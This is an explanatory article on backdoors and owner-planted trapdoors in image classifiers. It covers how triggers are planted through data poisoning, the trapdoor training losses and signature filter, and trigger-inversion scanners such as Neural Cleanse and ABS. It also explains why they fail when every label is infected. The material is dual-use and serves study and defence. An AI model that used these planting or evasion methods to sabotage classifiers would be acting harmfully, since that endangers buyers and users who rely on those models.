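# Detecting backdoors and trapdoors in image classifiers, and why detection fails when most labels carry them

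## Backdoors, trapdoors and who looks for them

A backdoor in an image classifier is a trained-in link between a fixed visual pattern and one of the classifier's labels. The link does nothing on ordinary pictures, but when the pattern appears, the classifier gives the chosen label almost regardless of what else the picture shows. Someone who suspects a backdoor in a finished classifier knows neither the pattern nor the label and has to work out both from the model. The best-known tests compare the labels and look for one that behaves oddly. This makes sense if an attacker has tampered with one label out of many, but much less sense if most labels carry a planted pattern. An attacker can cause this with a single pattern, and an owner may do it to protect the model.

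### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of pixel values and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Its answer is the label with the highest probability. In MNIST, a public collection of small greyscale handwritten digits, the labels are the ten digits. A classifier for German road signs may have 43 labels, and a face recogniser has one for each person it is trained to recognise. The classifier uses a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training adjusts the weights to bring the network's answers on a large set of labelled pictures as close as possible to the labels. The trainer then checks accuracy on pictures that were not in the training set.

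Training picks up any regularity that connects pictures with labels, including one that an attacker has planted. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) first demonstrated this in *BadNets*. They copied a random sample of the MNIST training pictures, stamped a mark in the bottom right corner of each copy, gave the copies labels of their choice, and trained a standard network on the originals and copies together. They did not change the network's architecture, because in their scenario the customer specifies it, so the backdoor had to be in the weights. A single bright pixel worked as the mark. Across all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of marked test images. Its error on unmarked digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and in some runs it was slightly lower.

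The mark is called the trigger. The attack success rate is how often the model assigns the trigger's label to inputs that carry the trigger. An infected label is a label that some planted trigger leads to.

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues repeated the attack on digits, road signs and two collections of faces. They stamped a trigger, a white corner square covering roughly 1% of the picture, on 10% to 20% of the training images and relabelled them. The attack succeeded between 97.03% and 99.90% of the time. Accuracy on normal pictures fell by less than 0.7 percentage points on three tasks and by 2.62 points on the fourth, a face recognition task with few training images.

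Gu and colleagues also built a detector for US traffic signs that misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a trigger about the size of a sticky note. They then put a real yellow sticky note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A customer who checks such a model before accepting it will measure its accuracy on her own pictures. The model passes because she doesn't know about the trigger and her pictures don't contain it. Retraining the model for a new task may not remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained it on Swedish ones, as a customer might with a downloaded model. Its accuracy was then 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger.

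Attackers have since found subtler triggers. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists blended patterns, reflections, sunglasses, earrings and triggers that change from one input to the next. NIST says most defences target image classifiers whose backdoors use a fixed pattern, and the stamped square is still the case to understand first.

### Adversarial examples, and the owner's use of backdoors

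An attacker can also fool a classifier without tampering with its training, by changing a picture, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. The attacker typically finds the change by optimisation. Starting from a photograph of a stop sign, for example, she computes which small pixel changes raise the probability of the label she wants, applies them, and repeats. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. NIST classifies them as evasion, which happens when a model is in use, and backdoors as poisoning, which happens in training.

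Wang and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial changes in two further ways. They say that an adversarial change works only on the image for which the attacker computed it, whereas a trigger works on arbitrary images, and that a backdoor requires someone to modify the model. The first distinction does not always hold, because by 2017 researchers had already found "universal" perturbations, single changes that fool an untampered classifier on many different images. Gu and colleagues cite that work. The need for someone to modify the model still separates backdoors from adversarial changes.

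A scanner (the person or program that examines a trained model for infected labels) cannot tell from the weights whether someone planted a backdoor or it arose naturally. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a multi-year US intelligence research programme on backdoor detection, describes models that developed backdoor-like weaknesses on their own, from shortcuts in their training data. A common example is a model that always associates cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a "natural trojan" much as she would a planted one. NIST also cites a more general result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without some assumption about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data. Every scanning method therefore relies on an assumption about planted backdoors, for instance that the trigger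 is small or that few labels have one, and how well the method works depends on how accurate that assumption is.

*Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) uses backdoors as a defence. The model's owner plants a pattern, called a trapdoor, as bait. An attacker who searches for an adversarial example by optimisation tends to find the trapdoor, because it is easier to find than any natural weakness, and the resulting input resembles the trapdoor closely enough for the owner to recognise it. The paper defines a trapdoor as a perturbation Δ that belongs to one label y, such that the model assigns x + Δ to y for every input x. This definition also fits a backdoor's trigger reasonably well, and the techniques for planting the two are similar. A trapdoor differs in that the owner planted it and knows what it is for, so a label with a trapdoor also counts as infected, even though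 the infection is benign.

### Two people with the same tests

The first person with a reason to scan for an attacker's backdoor is a buyer. She may have sent her data to a cloud provider for training, or downloaded a model from a public repository. If the scan finds something, she can reject the model or try to repair it. Reese and colleagues explain that their programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors and repositories and can see little or none of the data used to train them.

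An attacker has a reason as well. She wants an adversarial example that works on a protected model without setting off the owner's alarm. Shan and colleagues consider a "skilled" adversary, who knows that the model contains trapdoors but not what they look like, and for whom the published backdoor detectors are an obvious thing to try. If they show her where the trapdoors are, she can attempt to remove them from her own copy, compute adversarial examples on the cleaned copy, and use these against the original. (Finding the trapdoors does not finish the job: Shan and colleagues report that examples from a cleaned copy seldom worked on the protected model.)

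The buyer and the attacker run the same tests on models. A test that misses infected labels leaves the buyer with a sabotaged model, but it also keeps the owner's trapdoors hidden from the attacker. Better scanning would help the buyer find backdoors and the attacker find trapdoors, which is a problem for anyone who wants both to buy models safely and to protect them with trapdoors. Even if a vendor uses trapdoors honestly, a scan that works will report infected labels, and the buyer won't be able to tell from the report that the vendor meant well.

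### Three patterns of infection

Detection depends heavily on how many labels are infected and by how many triggers. A classifier with the ten digits as labels is enough to illustrate the possible cases.

Suppose first that an attacker plants one trigger, a white square in the corner, and ties it to the label 4. Any digit with the square on it becomes a 4. One label is infected and the other nine are clean. (The single-target attacks on MNIST in *BadNets* were narrower than this: each turned one particular digit into one other. Most later work means the broader version, in which the trigger overrides whatever the picture shows.)

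An owner can protect the whole model with all-label trapdoors. Each of the ten digits gets its own trigger, which works on images of the other nine. The model classifies an image of a 3 as a 7 if it carries the trigger for 7, and as a 0 if it carries the trigger for 0.

An all-to-all attack also uses a single trigger, but the wrong label it produces depends on the image's true label. Gu and colleagues trained a network to classify a marked digit as the next one up, so that 3 became 4 and 4 became 5. The network gave the intended wrong label on more than 99% of marked images, and its average error on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network without the backdoor.

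| Pattern | Triggers | Infected labels | What a stamped 3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One infected label | 1 | 1 of 10 | A 4, like every other stamped digit |
| All-label trapdoors | 10 | 10 of 10 | Whichever other digit the trigger belongs to |
| All-to-all attack | 1 | 10 of 10 | A 4, while a stamped 4 becomes a 5 |

The last two patterns both infect every label, but their difference matters when a scanner searches for a pattern that sends all images to 4. The model with trapdoors has such a pattern because its owner put it there. In the all-to-all model, the attacker's trigger sends only the 3s to 4 and sends the other digits to other labels.

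Wang and colleagues assume that most labels in a model are uninfected, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden is unlikely to risk detection by embedding many backdoors. This is a sensible guess about attackers, although the all-to-all attack, which predates their paper, can infect every label with a single trigger. An owner who uses trapdoors as a defense has the opposite incentive, to infect every label, because any label without a trapdoor is unprotected.

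A model's capacity also does little to limit how many labels can carry triggers. Shan and colleagues trained a trapdoor for each of the 1,283 labels in a face recogniser, and every trapdoor worked at least 97% of the time. Across their four tasks, putting a trapdoor on every label lowered normal accuracy by at most 1.04%. Wang and colleagues had used the same collection of faces and found that average attack success dropped noticeably once more than 15.6% of the labels were infected. The two groups used different triggers, which may explain the difference. On smaller label sets (digits, road signs, 65 faces), Wang and colleagues could also put a trigger on every label without loss of accuracy.

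### What a scanner may hold

Scanning methods differ in what they require, and much of the disagreement over which is best stems from different assumptions about who will use them. A user may have up to five things: the model itself, a few clean images with correct labels, the training set, the live inputs that reach the model in use, and clean reference models (models known to be uninfected).

Both the buyer and the attacker normally have the model. Shan and colleagues assume the attacker knows its architecture and all its weights, but not the owner's training data or the detection filter. A scanner that has only the weights can look for statistical anomalies in them without running the model on any images. Reese and colleagues found that this kind of analysis was quick and needed little computation. It worked best on smaller models and when reference models were available, and much worse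 on large, complex models.

A few clean images help a scanner a good deal, because it can alter them and check how the model's output changes. Wang and colleagues assume a defender who has the model, some correctly labelled samples and enough computing power to use them. An attacker can usually get equivalent resources. She may not have the owner's images, but she needs some images to attack with anyway, and road signs, for example, are easy to photograph. Methods that work from the model and a few images are therefore as useful to the attacker as to the buyer.

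Some detectors need the training set. If a backdoor was planted using stamped pictures, those pictures are in the data, and a method such as Activation Clustering looks for them by grouping the training images according to the network's internal response to each. But a buyer who downloads a model seldom gets the data with it. A client who supplies the data to a server for training is not much better off. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) conclude that these detectors are useless to such a client, because a dishonest server can train on other data and lie about it. The detectors can be used by people who train their own models on data from elsewhere.

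Whoever operates the model can inspect its live inputs. STRIP lays other images over an incoming picture and measures how much the model's answer varies. A trigger tends to override everything else in the picture, so the answer changes little when one is present. This can stop an attack in progress, but it can't help a buyer detect a backdoor before the first triggered picture arrives. It also doesn't help find trapdoors, because in that case the attacker makes the suspicious inputs.

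Clean reference models give a scanner a baseline for normal behaviour from outside the suspect model, which matters when every label in that model may be infected. They are also the most expensive resource to obtain. One approach in NIST's survey trains a second classifier to tell infected models from clean ones, which requires thousands of "shadow" models as training examples. In the programme that Reese and colleagues describe, the evaluators prepared sets of benign and infected models for the teams. A buyer who outsourced her training because she could not afford it is unlikely to train thousands of models herself.

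## How an owner plants a trapdoor in every label

Shan and colleagues plant a trapdoor in much the same way that an attacker plants a backdoor, except that the trigger leads to a label the owner wants to protect. Protecting a label means catching people who try to make the classifier give that label to other pictures. A trapdoor for the speed-limit sign, for example, is meant to catch an attacker who wants the classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit.

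The bait relies on how attackers search. Training and attacks both lower a loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is far from some desired label and low when it is close. Training does this by changing the weights, while an attack changes the picture. In a network with a trapdoor, one small fixed change to almost any picture sharply lowers the loss, so Shan and colleagues expect the attacker's search to find that change before it reaches a natural weak spot.

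### Mixing the trigger into a picture

A trigger consists of a pattern δ and a mask M. The pattern is an array the size of the picture, with a colour value for every pixel. The mask determines where the pattern goes and how strongly it shows. If a pixel has the value x in the original picture, its new value is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

where m is the mask's value at that pixel. With m = 0 the pixel stays as it was, and with m = 1 the pattern replaces it completely. Shan and colleagues use only two mask values: 0 outside the trigger and a small constant κ, the mask ratio, inside it. They generally set κ to 0.1. A pixel with a brightness of 200 that lies under a pattern value of 50 then becomes 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 50 = 185. The result is a faint tint, much harder to see than the opaque white square in the backdoor experiments of *Neural Cleanse*.

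To protect a single label, they use one square of 6×6 pixels in the bottom right corner. To protect all labels they need triggers that the network can tell apart, so each label gets its own set of five 3×3 squares at random positions. They draw the brightness values inside the squares from normal distributions, choosing the mean and spread separately for each trapdoor. On a handwritten digit of 28×28 pixels, five squares cover at most 45 of the 784 pixels, or just under 6%. The face pictures are larger, 224 pixels on each side, and the squares grow to 21 pixels on each side. (For this model the paper lists a mask ratio of 0.2 in its configuration details, although it gives 0.1 elsewhere for all the trapdoors.)

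### Training for one label and for all of them

Write F(x) for the network's output on picture x, y for the picture's true label, and ℓ for the loss. To protect one label t with trigger Δ, the owner looks for weights that minimise

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · ℓ(t, F(x + Δ))

over the training pictures whose true label is not t. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is low when the network assigns t to pictures that carry the trigger, and λ sets how much this counts relative to ordinary accuracy. An attacker planting a backdoor has the same two aims.

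For all labels, the owner gives each label t its own trigger Δₜ and adds up the trapdoor terms:

ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · Σ ℓ(t, F(x + Δₜ)), summed over every label t other than y

With ten digits, a picture of a 3 contributes one ordinary term and nine trapdoor terms, one for each of the other digits.

The owner must also decide how many stamped pictures to mix in. Shan and colleagues found that the network failed to learn the trapdoor when there were very few, for example when the ratio of stamped to clean pictures fell below 0.03 for road signs. Above that level, detection worked well. The ratio they used in the main experiments is unclear, because the appendix gives 0.5 for every model in one place and 0.1 (0.01 for faces) in another. The extra training time was modest, with the road-sign and face models needing 30 passes through the training data instead of 20. The digit model and the model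 for CIFAR-10, a public collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, needed no extra passes.

### The signature and the alarm

Trapdoors protect a model only by making attacks recognisable when they arrive. With detection switched off, nearly all the attacks that Shan and colleagues tried on their trapdoored models succeeded more than 90% of the time, roughly as often as on unprotected models.

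To do this the owner needs a record of how the network responds to each trigger. She stamps the trigger on many sample pictures, runs them through the network, and notes the activations (the outputs of the individual neurons) just before the softmax layer, the final step that turns scores into probabilities. For one picture this gives a list of numbers, g(x). The trapdoor's signature is the average of these lists:

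Sₜ = the mean of g(x + Δₜ) over pictures x that the model does not already assign to t

After the model classifies a picture, a filter compares the picture's activations with the signature for the assigned label. It uses cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, which equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the similarity exceeds a threshold φₜ, the filter flags the picture as adversarial. The filter makes only one comparison per picture, however many trapdoors the model contains.

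The owner sets the threshold φₜ using pictures she knows are harmless. If she can accept false alarms on 5% of them, she sets φₜ at the 95th percentile of their similarity to the signature. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but lets more attacks through.

The comparison uses activations because an adversarial example need not look like the trigger. In the tests, one standard attack could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels out of 255, while a trigger at a mask ratio of 0.1 can shift a pixel by about 25, so the attacker could not always have reproduced the squares even if she had known about them. But her image has a similar effect to a stamped one deeper in the network. On the road-sign model, signatures from any layer after the first two caught more than 96% of the examples from a strong attack, at a 5% false alarm rate, and signatures from random samples of about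 900 neurons in those later layers did about as well.

The owner has to keep the filter and the signatures secret. If they leak, the owner can reset both the trapdoors and the filter, according to Shan and colleagues.

### What the theorem proves

Shan and colleagues support the design with two theorems. Suppose that stamping a trapdoor on any picture the model does not already assign to t produces t with probability at least 1 − μ, for some small μ. According to the first theorem, an adversarial picture also produces t with at least that probability if its activations point in nearly the same direction as those of the stamped picture.

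The second theorem covers an attacker whose pictures differ from the owner's. The total variation distance ρ is the largest difference between the two collections in the probability of any one event. The guaranteed success rate falls to 1 − (μ + ρ). For example, if a trapdoor works 97% of the time and the distance is 0.05, the guarantee is 92%. Shan and colleagues infer that an owner should plant her trapdoors using a large and varied set of pictures.

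In both theorems, an attack's success follows from its resemblance to the trapdoor. The alarm depends on the converse, that a successful attack will resemble the trapdoor, which neither theorem establishes. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not prove an attacker will always follow the trapdoor, and they call the trapdoor a sufficient but not necessary condition for a successful attack. The natural weak spots may remain, and an attack that reaches one could have quite different activations.

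The proof also treats activation vectors that point in nearly the same direction as nearly equal. This step is loose because cosine similarity ignores magnitude, so two vectors can have a similarity of 1 even when one is twice the other. The gap probably matters little in practice, since the case for the defence rests on experiments.

### Detection with every label protected

The main experiments use a "static" attacker, who treats the model as unprotected. Shan and colleagues gave this attacker six published methods. The simplest, FGSM, changes the picture in a single step along the gradient of the loss, while PGD takes many small steps. CW and ElasticNet search for the smallest effective change. When a defence hides the gradient, BPDA substitutes an approximation. SPSA doesn't use the gradient at all, and instead tries small random changes and measures their effects.

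They first checked that the trapdoor was what made the attacks detectable. On a road-sign model with one trapdoor, adversarial pictures were clearly more similar to the signature than harmless pictures, for all six methods. On the same kind of model without a trapdoor, the two groups did not separate. This control rules out the possibility that the filter would flag adversarial pictures in any network.

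They then ran the six attacks on models for four tasks, with a trapdoor on every label. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary pictures and the range of detection rates over the six attacks, with the threshold set for 5% false alarms.

| Task | Labels | Accuracy without trapdoors | Accuracy with trapdoors | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 99.2% | 98.6% | 94.1–100% |
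| Road signs | 43 | 97.3% | 96.3% | 95.6–98.3% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 87.3% | 86.9% | 94.0–100% |
| Faces | 1,283 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 94.8–100% |

The number of labels with trapdoors made little difference to detection. Compared with face models that had only one trapdoor, detection fell for four of the six attacks, by at most 2.5 percentage points. Shan and colleagues suspect that trapdoors interfere with one another when there are many, and suggest that an owner could place them more carefully instead of at random.

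Other detectors did somewhat worse on the same models. Averaged over the six attacks, trapdoors caught 97% or 98% of adversarial examples on each task, while MagNet, the next most consistent method, caught 93% to 95%, usually with slightly more false alarms. When the attacker set CW to produce examples that the model would misclassify with high confidence, the detection rate of another method, LID, dropped below 2%, while trapdoors still caught 97% or more. Shan and colleagues think that a high-confidence search is more likely to pass over shallow natural dips and follow the strong artificial one.

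A false-alarm rate of 5% is high for a system in everyday use. Suppose a classifier receives 100,000 pictures a day, of which 100 are adversarial. A filter that detects 94% of attacks at this setting catches 94 of them but also flags nearly 5,000 harmless pictures. Shan and colleagues also report results at 2% false alarms, where detection was at least 88.3% across all labels. That would still mean about 2,000 false alarms a day in this example. The defence is therefore easier to justify where a flagged picture causes little inconvenience, such as a second look at someone's face at a door, than where a person must investigate every alarm.

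Liu and Chen (2024), in *Trap-MID*, provide some independent evidence of how much trapdoors reduce accuracy. They built five-square trapdoors into a face recogniser for 1,000 people. Its accuracy fell from 86.21% without trapdoors to 85.01% with a mask ratio of 0.2 and 83.98% with a ratio of 0.1. These losses of 1.2 and 2.2 points are larger than the maximum of 1.04 that Shan and colleagues report. But they come from a single training run at each setting, and the unprotected model's accuracy varied by almost a point between runs. Protecting every label seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, though probably sometimes by more than in the original experiments.

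### Trapdoors against other attacks

Liu and Chen built those models for a different purpose, to stop model inversion, in which an attacker uses a face recogniser to find out what the people in its training data look like. The attacker searches for pictures that the model confidently assigns to one person, and uses an image generator trained on public faces to keep the results realistic. A trapdoor might mislead this search too, because triggering it could be an easier way to get a confident answer than reproducing the person's real features.

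The five squares hardly helped. The strongest inversion attack Liu and Chen tried produced faces that a separate classifier recognised as the right person 95.81% of the time on the unprotected model, and between 93% and 96% of the time on the models with squares. Liu and Chen think the squares look unnatural, so the attacker's check for realism steers the search away from them. They replaced the squares with a trigger blended into the whole picture at a ratio of only 0.02, and adjusted it during training to be hard to notice. The attack's success rate then fell to 6.23%, but the model lost nearly five points of accuracy.

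These models could also detect adversarial examples, using the signature test from the 2020 paper. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test caught over 78% of the examples from AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. The original defence caught 94%, but the comparison is rough because the triggers, the model and the attacks all differ.

The privacy result has not held up well. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, retested Trap-MID and several other defences with different face data and a different attack. After simple changes to how it optimises, the attack recovered recognisable faces from the model with trapdoors nearly as often as from an undefended one. They argue that when a defence is tested against one fixed attack, a failed search can look like real protection. The 2020 results have a related weakness. The attacks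 in those tests did succeed and the filter caught them, but this only shows where six particular searches end up.

Other recent work uses the honeypot idea for different purposes. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a side branch of the network as bait for the backdoor. The branch absorbs the attacker's trigger during training, and the owner cuts the branch off afterwards. A defence called DARCY uses trapdoors in text classifiers. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) covers the original use, catching adversarial pictures, by summarising the results of the 2020 paper, which remains the main source for how well the method works.

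### Whether it helps to remove the trapdoors

An attacker who removes the trapdoors from her own copy of the model still has to fool the deployed model, which keeps them. Her adversarial examples therefore have to transfer, that is, work on a model other than the one she computed them on. Shan and colleagues tested several ways to obtain a copy without trapdoors.

The first method tried was pruning, which deletes neurons that seem redundant in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Pruning models with one protected label reduced their accuracy on ordinary pictures by more than 32%. It also changed the models so much that they were no longer a good guide to the deployed originals, so fewer than 5% of the adversarial examples from the pruned models worked on the originals.

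The attacker can also train a substitute from scratch by sending the deployed model many pictures and using its answers as labels. In tests on road-sign models with one trapdoor, the substitute consistently inherited the trapdoor, and the filter caught more than 95% of the examples the attacker computed on the substitute. In *HoneypotNet* (2025), the owner exploits this kind of inheritance by replacing the model's last layer with one whose answers plant a backdoor in any copy trained on them.

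A stronger test gives the attacker full knowledge of the trigger, including its shape, position and intensity. She can then make a copy of the model unlearn it, typically by training further on pictures that carry the trigger but have their correct labels. This cut the trapdoor's success rate from 99% to about 2%. The alarm also became almost useless against adversarial examples made with the cleaned copy. On road signs, it detected 7.42% of them, hardly more than the 5% of harmless pictures it flags. But these examples rarely fooled the deployed model.

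Shan and colleagues finally gave the attacker the clean model from before the owner planted any trapdoors. No removal method could do better. Even so, adversarial examples built on the clean model transferred to the trapdoored model less often than those built on the unlearned copies. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the six attacks for the three tasks with published figures.

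| Deployed model | Examples from the unlearned copy | Examples from the original clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 0–4.7% | 0–3.0% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 0–6.7% | 0–2.8% |
| Faces | 0–4.1% | 0–2.1% |

Shan and colleagues write that this result surprised them. Their surprise is reasonable, because earlier findings they cite show that adversarial examples often transfer between models trained on similar data, and these two models agree on almost every ordinary picture. Their explanation is that a model with a trapdoor also has to learn the stamped pictures, which changes it enough to stop adversarial examples from transferring.

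They call the result definitive and conclude that attackers who remove trapdoors will fail however well they remove them. The experiments don't support quite so strong a claim. An example counts as a success only if the deployed model gives the exact label the attacker wanted, and neither column includes a comparison between two ordinary models, so it is hard to know how much of the failure is due to the trapdoor and how much to the difficulty of the task. The six attacks are also optimized against the model they are run on, with no special techniques to improve transfer. The unlearning experiments used models with one protected label. A model with a trapdoor on every label may well differ even more from its clean original, which would help the owner, but these experiments do not test that.

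An attacker can also break the basic version of the defence without removing the trapdoors, using stronger attacks that Shan and colleagues developed with the security researcher Nicholas Carlini.

The unlearning result is better for a buyer, who can use the cleaned copy and does not need anything to transfer. The drop from 99% to 2% is about as large as she could want. But the person doing the unlearning in this experiment knew the exact trigger. A buyer has to recover it from the model first, and when Shan and colleagues ran *Neural Cleanse* on their all-label models, it detected none of the trapdoors.

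## Recovering a candidate trigger for each label

Someone scanning a model for an unknown trigger can attack the model herself. In trigger inversion, she picks a label and searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to almost any picture. The search should end close to the planted trigger if the label has one. Otherwise it still produces a pattern, but usually a much larger one. She repeats the search for every label to get one candidate trigger for each, and then has to judge which of them someone planted.

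### The search in Neural Cleanse

Wang and colleagues describe a candidate trigger by a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. Shan and colleagues later used the same formula to plant trapdoors. An owner planting a trapdoor fixes m and Δ and trains the weights, while someone scanning a model keeps the weights fixed and adjusts m and Δ. The scan lets mask values vary continuously between 0 and 1, which makes it possible to calculate how a slight change to the mask would affect the model's output and to improve the mask step by step.

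For a label t, she minimises

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean pictures, where x′ is the stamped picture, f(x′) the model's output on it, and ℓ a standard loss called cross-entropy. The second term contains the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values over all pixels. Sixteen fully covered pixels have a norm of 16, and so do 160 pixels at a mask value of 0.1. Without this term, the search could simply paint a picture of t over everything.

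The weight λ balances the two aims. Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the trigger makes the classifier label more than 99% of the clean pictures as t, and they report that detection does not depend much on the exact percentage. They ran the search on training pictures, but test pictures worked about as well, which helps a buyer without the training set.

A planted trigger limits how large the pattern the scanner is searching for can be. Suppose a 4×4 white square makes the classifier label every digit as 4. The square has a norm of 16, so the smallest pattern with the same effect has a norm of at most 16. A clean label has no planted trigger, so its pattern must outweigh whatever else the picture shows, which normally takes more pixels.

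The limit applies to the smallest possible pattern, and a real search may settle on a larger one. If the attacker's trigger works on only 97% of pictures, the scanner may also need a slightly larger pattern to reach the 99% she requires. However, the faintness that hides a trigger from the eye also gives it a very small norm. On a handwritten digit, a trapdoor of five 3×3 squares at a mask ratio of 0.1 has a norm of at most 4.5.

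This argument holds for each label regardless of the others. Wang and colleagues planted separate triggers for several road-sign labels and recovered the correct trigger for each one.

### How close the recovered trigger comes

The table compares the norms of the attackers' triggers with the norms of the triggers that Wang and colleagues recovered. The last two models come from the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs a trigger to excite particular neurons and then retrains the model to connect those neurons with her target label.

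| Model | Original trigger | Recovered trigger | Recovered as share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| Faces, 1,283 people (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| Faces, 65 people (PubFig) | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Faces, Trojan Attack with a square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Faces, Trojan Attack with a watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

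In the first four models, the recovered trigger appeared in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it, but some pixels were missing and, in colour pictures, some were no longer white. Wang and colleagues explain that the model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty on size removes any pixels the backdoor does not need. Each recovered trigger worked on more than 97.5% of pictures.

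In the Trojan Attack models, the recovered triggers looked different from the originals, appeared elsewhere in the picture, and activated the neurons most involved in the backdoor only about half as strongly. Wang and colleagues tried to repair the model with the square trigger by deleting the 30% of neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. The recovered trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Testing the repair with only the recovered trigger would therefore have made the model seem nearly safe.

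Unlearning depended less on an accurate copy of the trigger. Wang and colleagues trained each model for one more pass on correctly labelled pictures, a fifth of them stamped with the recovered trigger. The original trigger then worked at most 6.70% of the time on any of the six models, compared with at most 1.41% when they stamped the pictures with the original trigger instead. So a buyer does not need an exact copy for unlearning, at least for triggers like these.

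A scan takes longer when a model has more labels. On the face recogniser with 1,283 labels, each search took 14.6 seconds on average and the whole scan took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. On larger models, a full scan could take up to 17 days. Wang and colleagues noticed that a search finds a rough answer in its first few steps and the remaining steps refine it. So they stopped all the searches early, after 35 minutes in total, and finished only those for the 100 labels with the smallest patterns and another 100 labels chosen at random. This cut the scan to 1.3 hours.

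The shortcut works because most labels are clean and the scanner can ignore them. An attacker looking for all the trapdoors in a fully protected face recogniser would still need to run all 1,283 searches, but these take only 5.2 hours in total, which would do little to deter them.

### Starting from single neurons

In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) start by looking for the backdoor inside the network, whereas Neural Cleanse uses the inside of the network only to calculate its next step. They argue that training on stamped pictures makes at least one neuron respond to the trigger, and that activating this neuron strongly is enough to produce the attacker's label. ABS stands for artificial brain stimulation, after the practice of applying a current to parts of a brain and observing the effect.

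The scanner runs a clean picture through the model and selects one neuron. It varies that neuron's activation, holds the other neurons in the layer at their observed values, and records the score of every label. In an example from Liu and colleagues, raising a neuron's activation from 20, its value on a normal picture, to 70 lifts the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2. The scanner repeats this with at least one picture of each label, looking for a neuron that raises the same label's score on every picture and raises the other labels' scores much less.

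In the networks Liu and colleagues studied, the graph of the score against the neuron's activation consists of straight-line segments, so the scanner could in principle calculate the whole curve. But the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so the scanner samples the curve instead, taking more samples where it bends.

A neuron that detects an ordinary feature, such as a wing, can also raise one label strongly. To separate the two cases, the scanner takes the ten most suspicious neurons and searches for a trigger that would activate each. She minimises

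w₁ · (change in the other neurons) − w₂ · (activation of the suspect neuron) + w₃ · |m|

with a heavy penalty if the mask exceeds a set size. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ balance the three aims. Ordinary neurons tend to respond to overlapping parts of a picture, so it is hard to activate one without disturbing others. A neuron tied to a trigger is easier to activate alone. Finally, the scanner stamps the recovered trigger on pictures she has held back and counts how many change label.

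Liu and colleagues tested this on 177 backdoored models and 144 clean ones, with one picture per label. In the backdoored models, the recovered triggers changed the classification of 77% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the model and the kind of trigger. The highest figure for any clean model was 80%. They also detected three attacks designed to spread the backdoor over many neurons, but had to examine 40 neurons per model instead of 10.

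The ABS paper reports that ABS does far better than Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models with patch and perturbation triggers. Neural Cleanse found the right label in 60% to 73% of these models with the full training set, and in 7% to 27% with one picture per label. The figure for ABS is 98% to 100%, but it is the average success rate of the recovered triggers, so it isn't directly comparable. The advantage with few pictures is probably real, because a search on ten pictures can easily find a small pattern that works on those ten and little else.

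ABS assumes that one neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor, that each infected label has one trigger, and that this trigger works on pictures of every other label. All-label trapdoors satisfy the last two conditions. Liu and colleagues leave attacks with multiple triggers to future work. They examined ten neurons per model and, on average, two to eight of them responded to a single planted trigger. Their settings would need to change for a model with many infected labels, because ten neurons are too few to cover 43 or 1,283 trapdoors.

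### Recovering a whole range of triggers

In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) ran the search repeatedly on the same backdoored model and got a different trigger each time. Many worked better than the attacker's own. They concluded that a model learns a range of triggers from the one it sees in training, and that a single recovered trigger may differ greatly from the original. For example, when the attacker used a small checkerboard, the model also responded to the checkerboard with its colours reversed.

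They therefore train a generator, a small network that turns random numbers z into triggers G(z), by minimising

max(0, β − F(G(z))) − α · H

F is the probability that the model gives the label under test to pictures carrying the generated trigger. The first term disappears once F reaches a chosen level β, such as 0.8. H estimates the entropy of the generator's output, which measures how varied the triggers are, and α sets the weight given to variety. The generator therefore learns to produce many different triggers that all work well enough. Repeating this with several values of β shows how the range of triggers widens as the required success rate falls.

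The scanner trains a generator to produce triggers for each label and treats the label as infected if their success rate exceeds a threshold chosen by the defender. The defender then makes the model unlearn the triggers generated for each label treated as infected.

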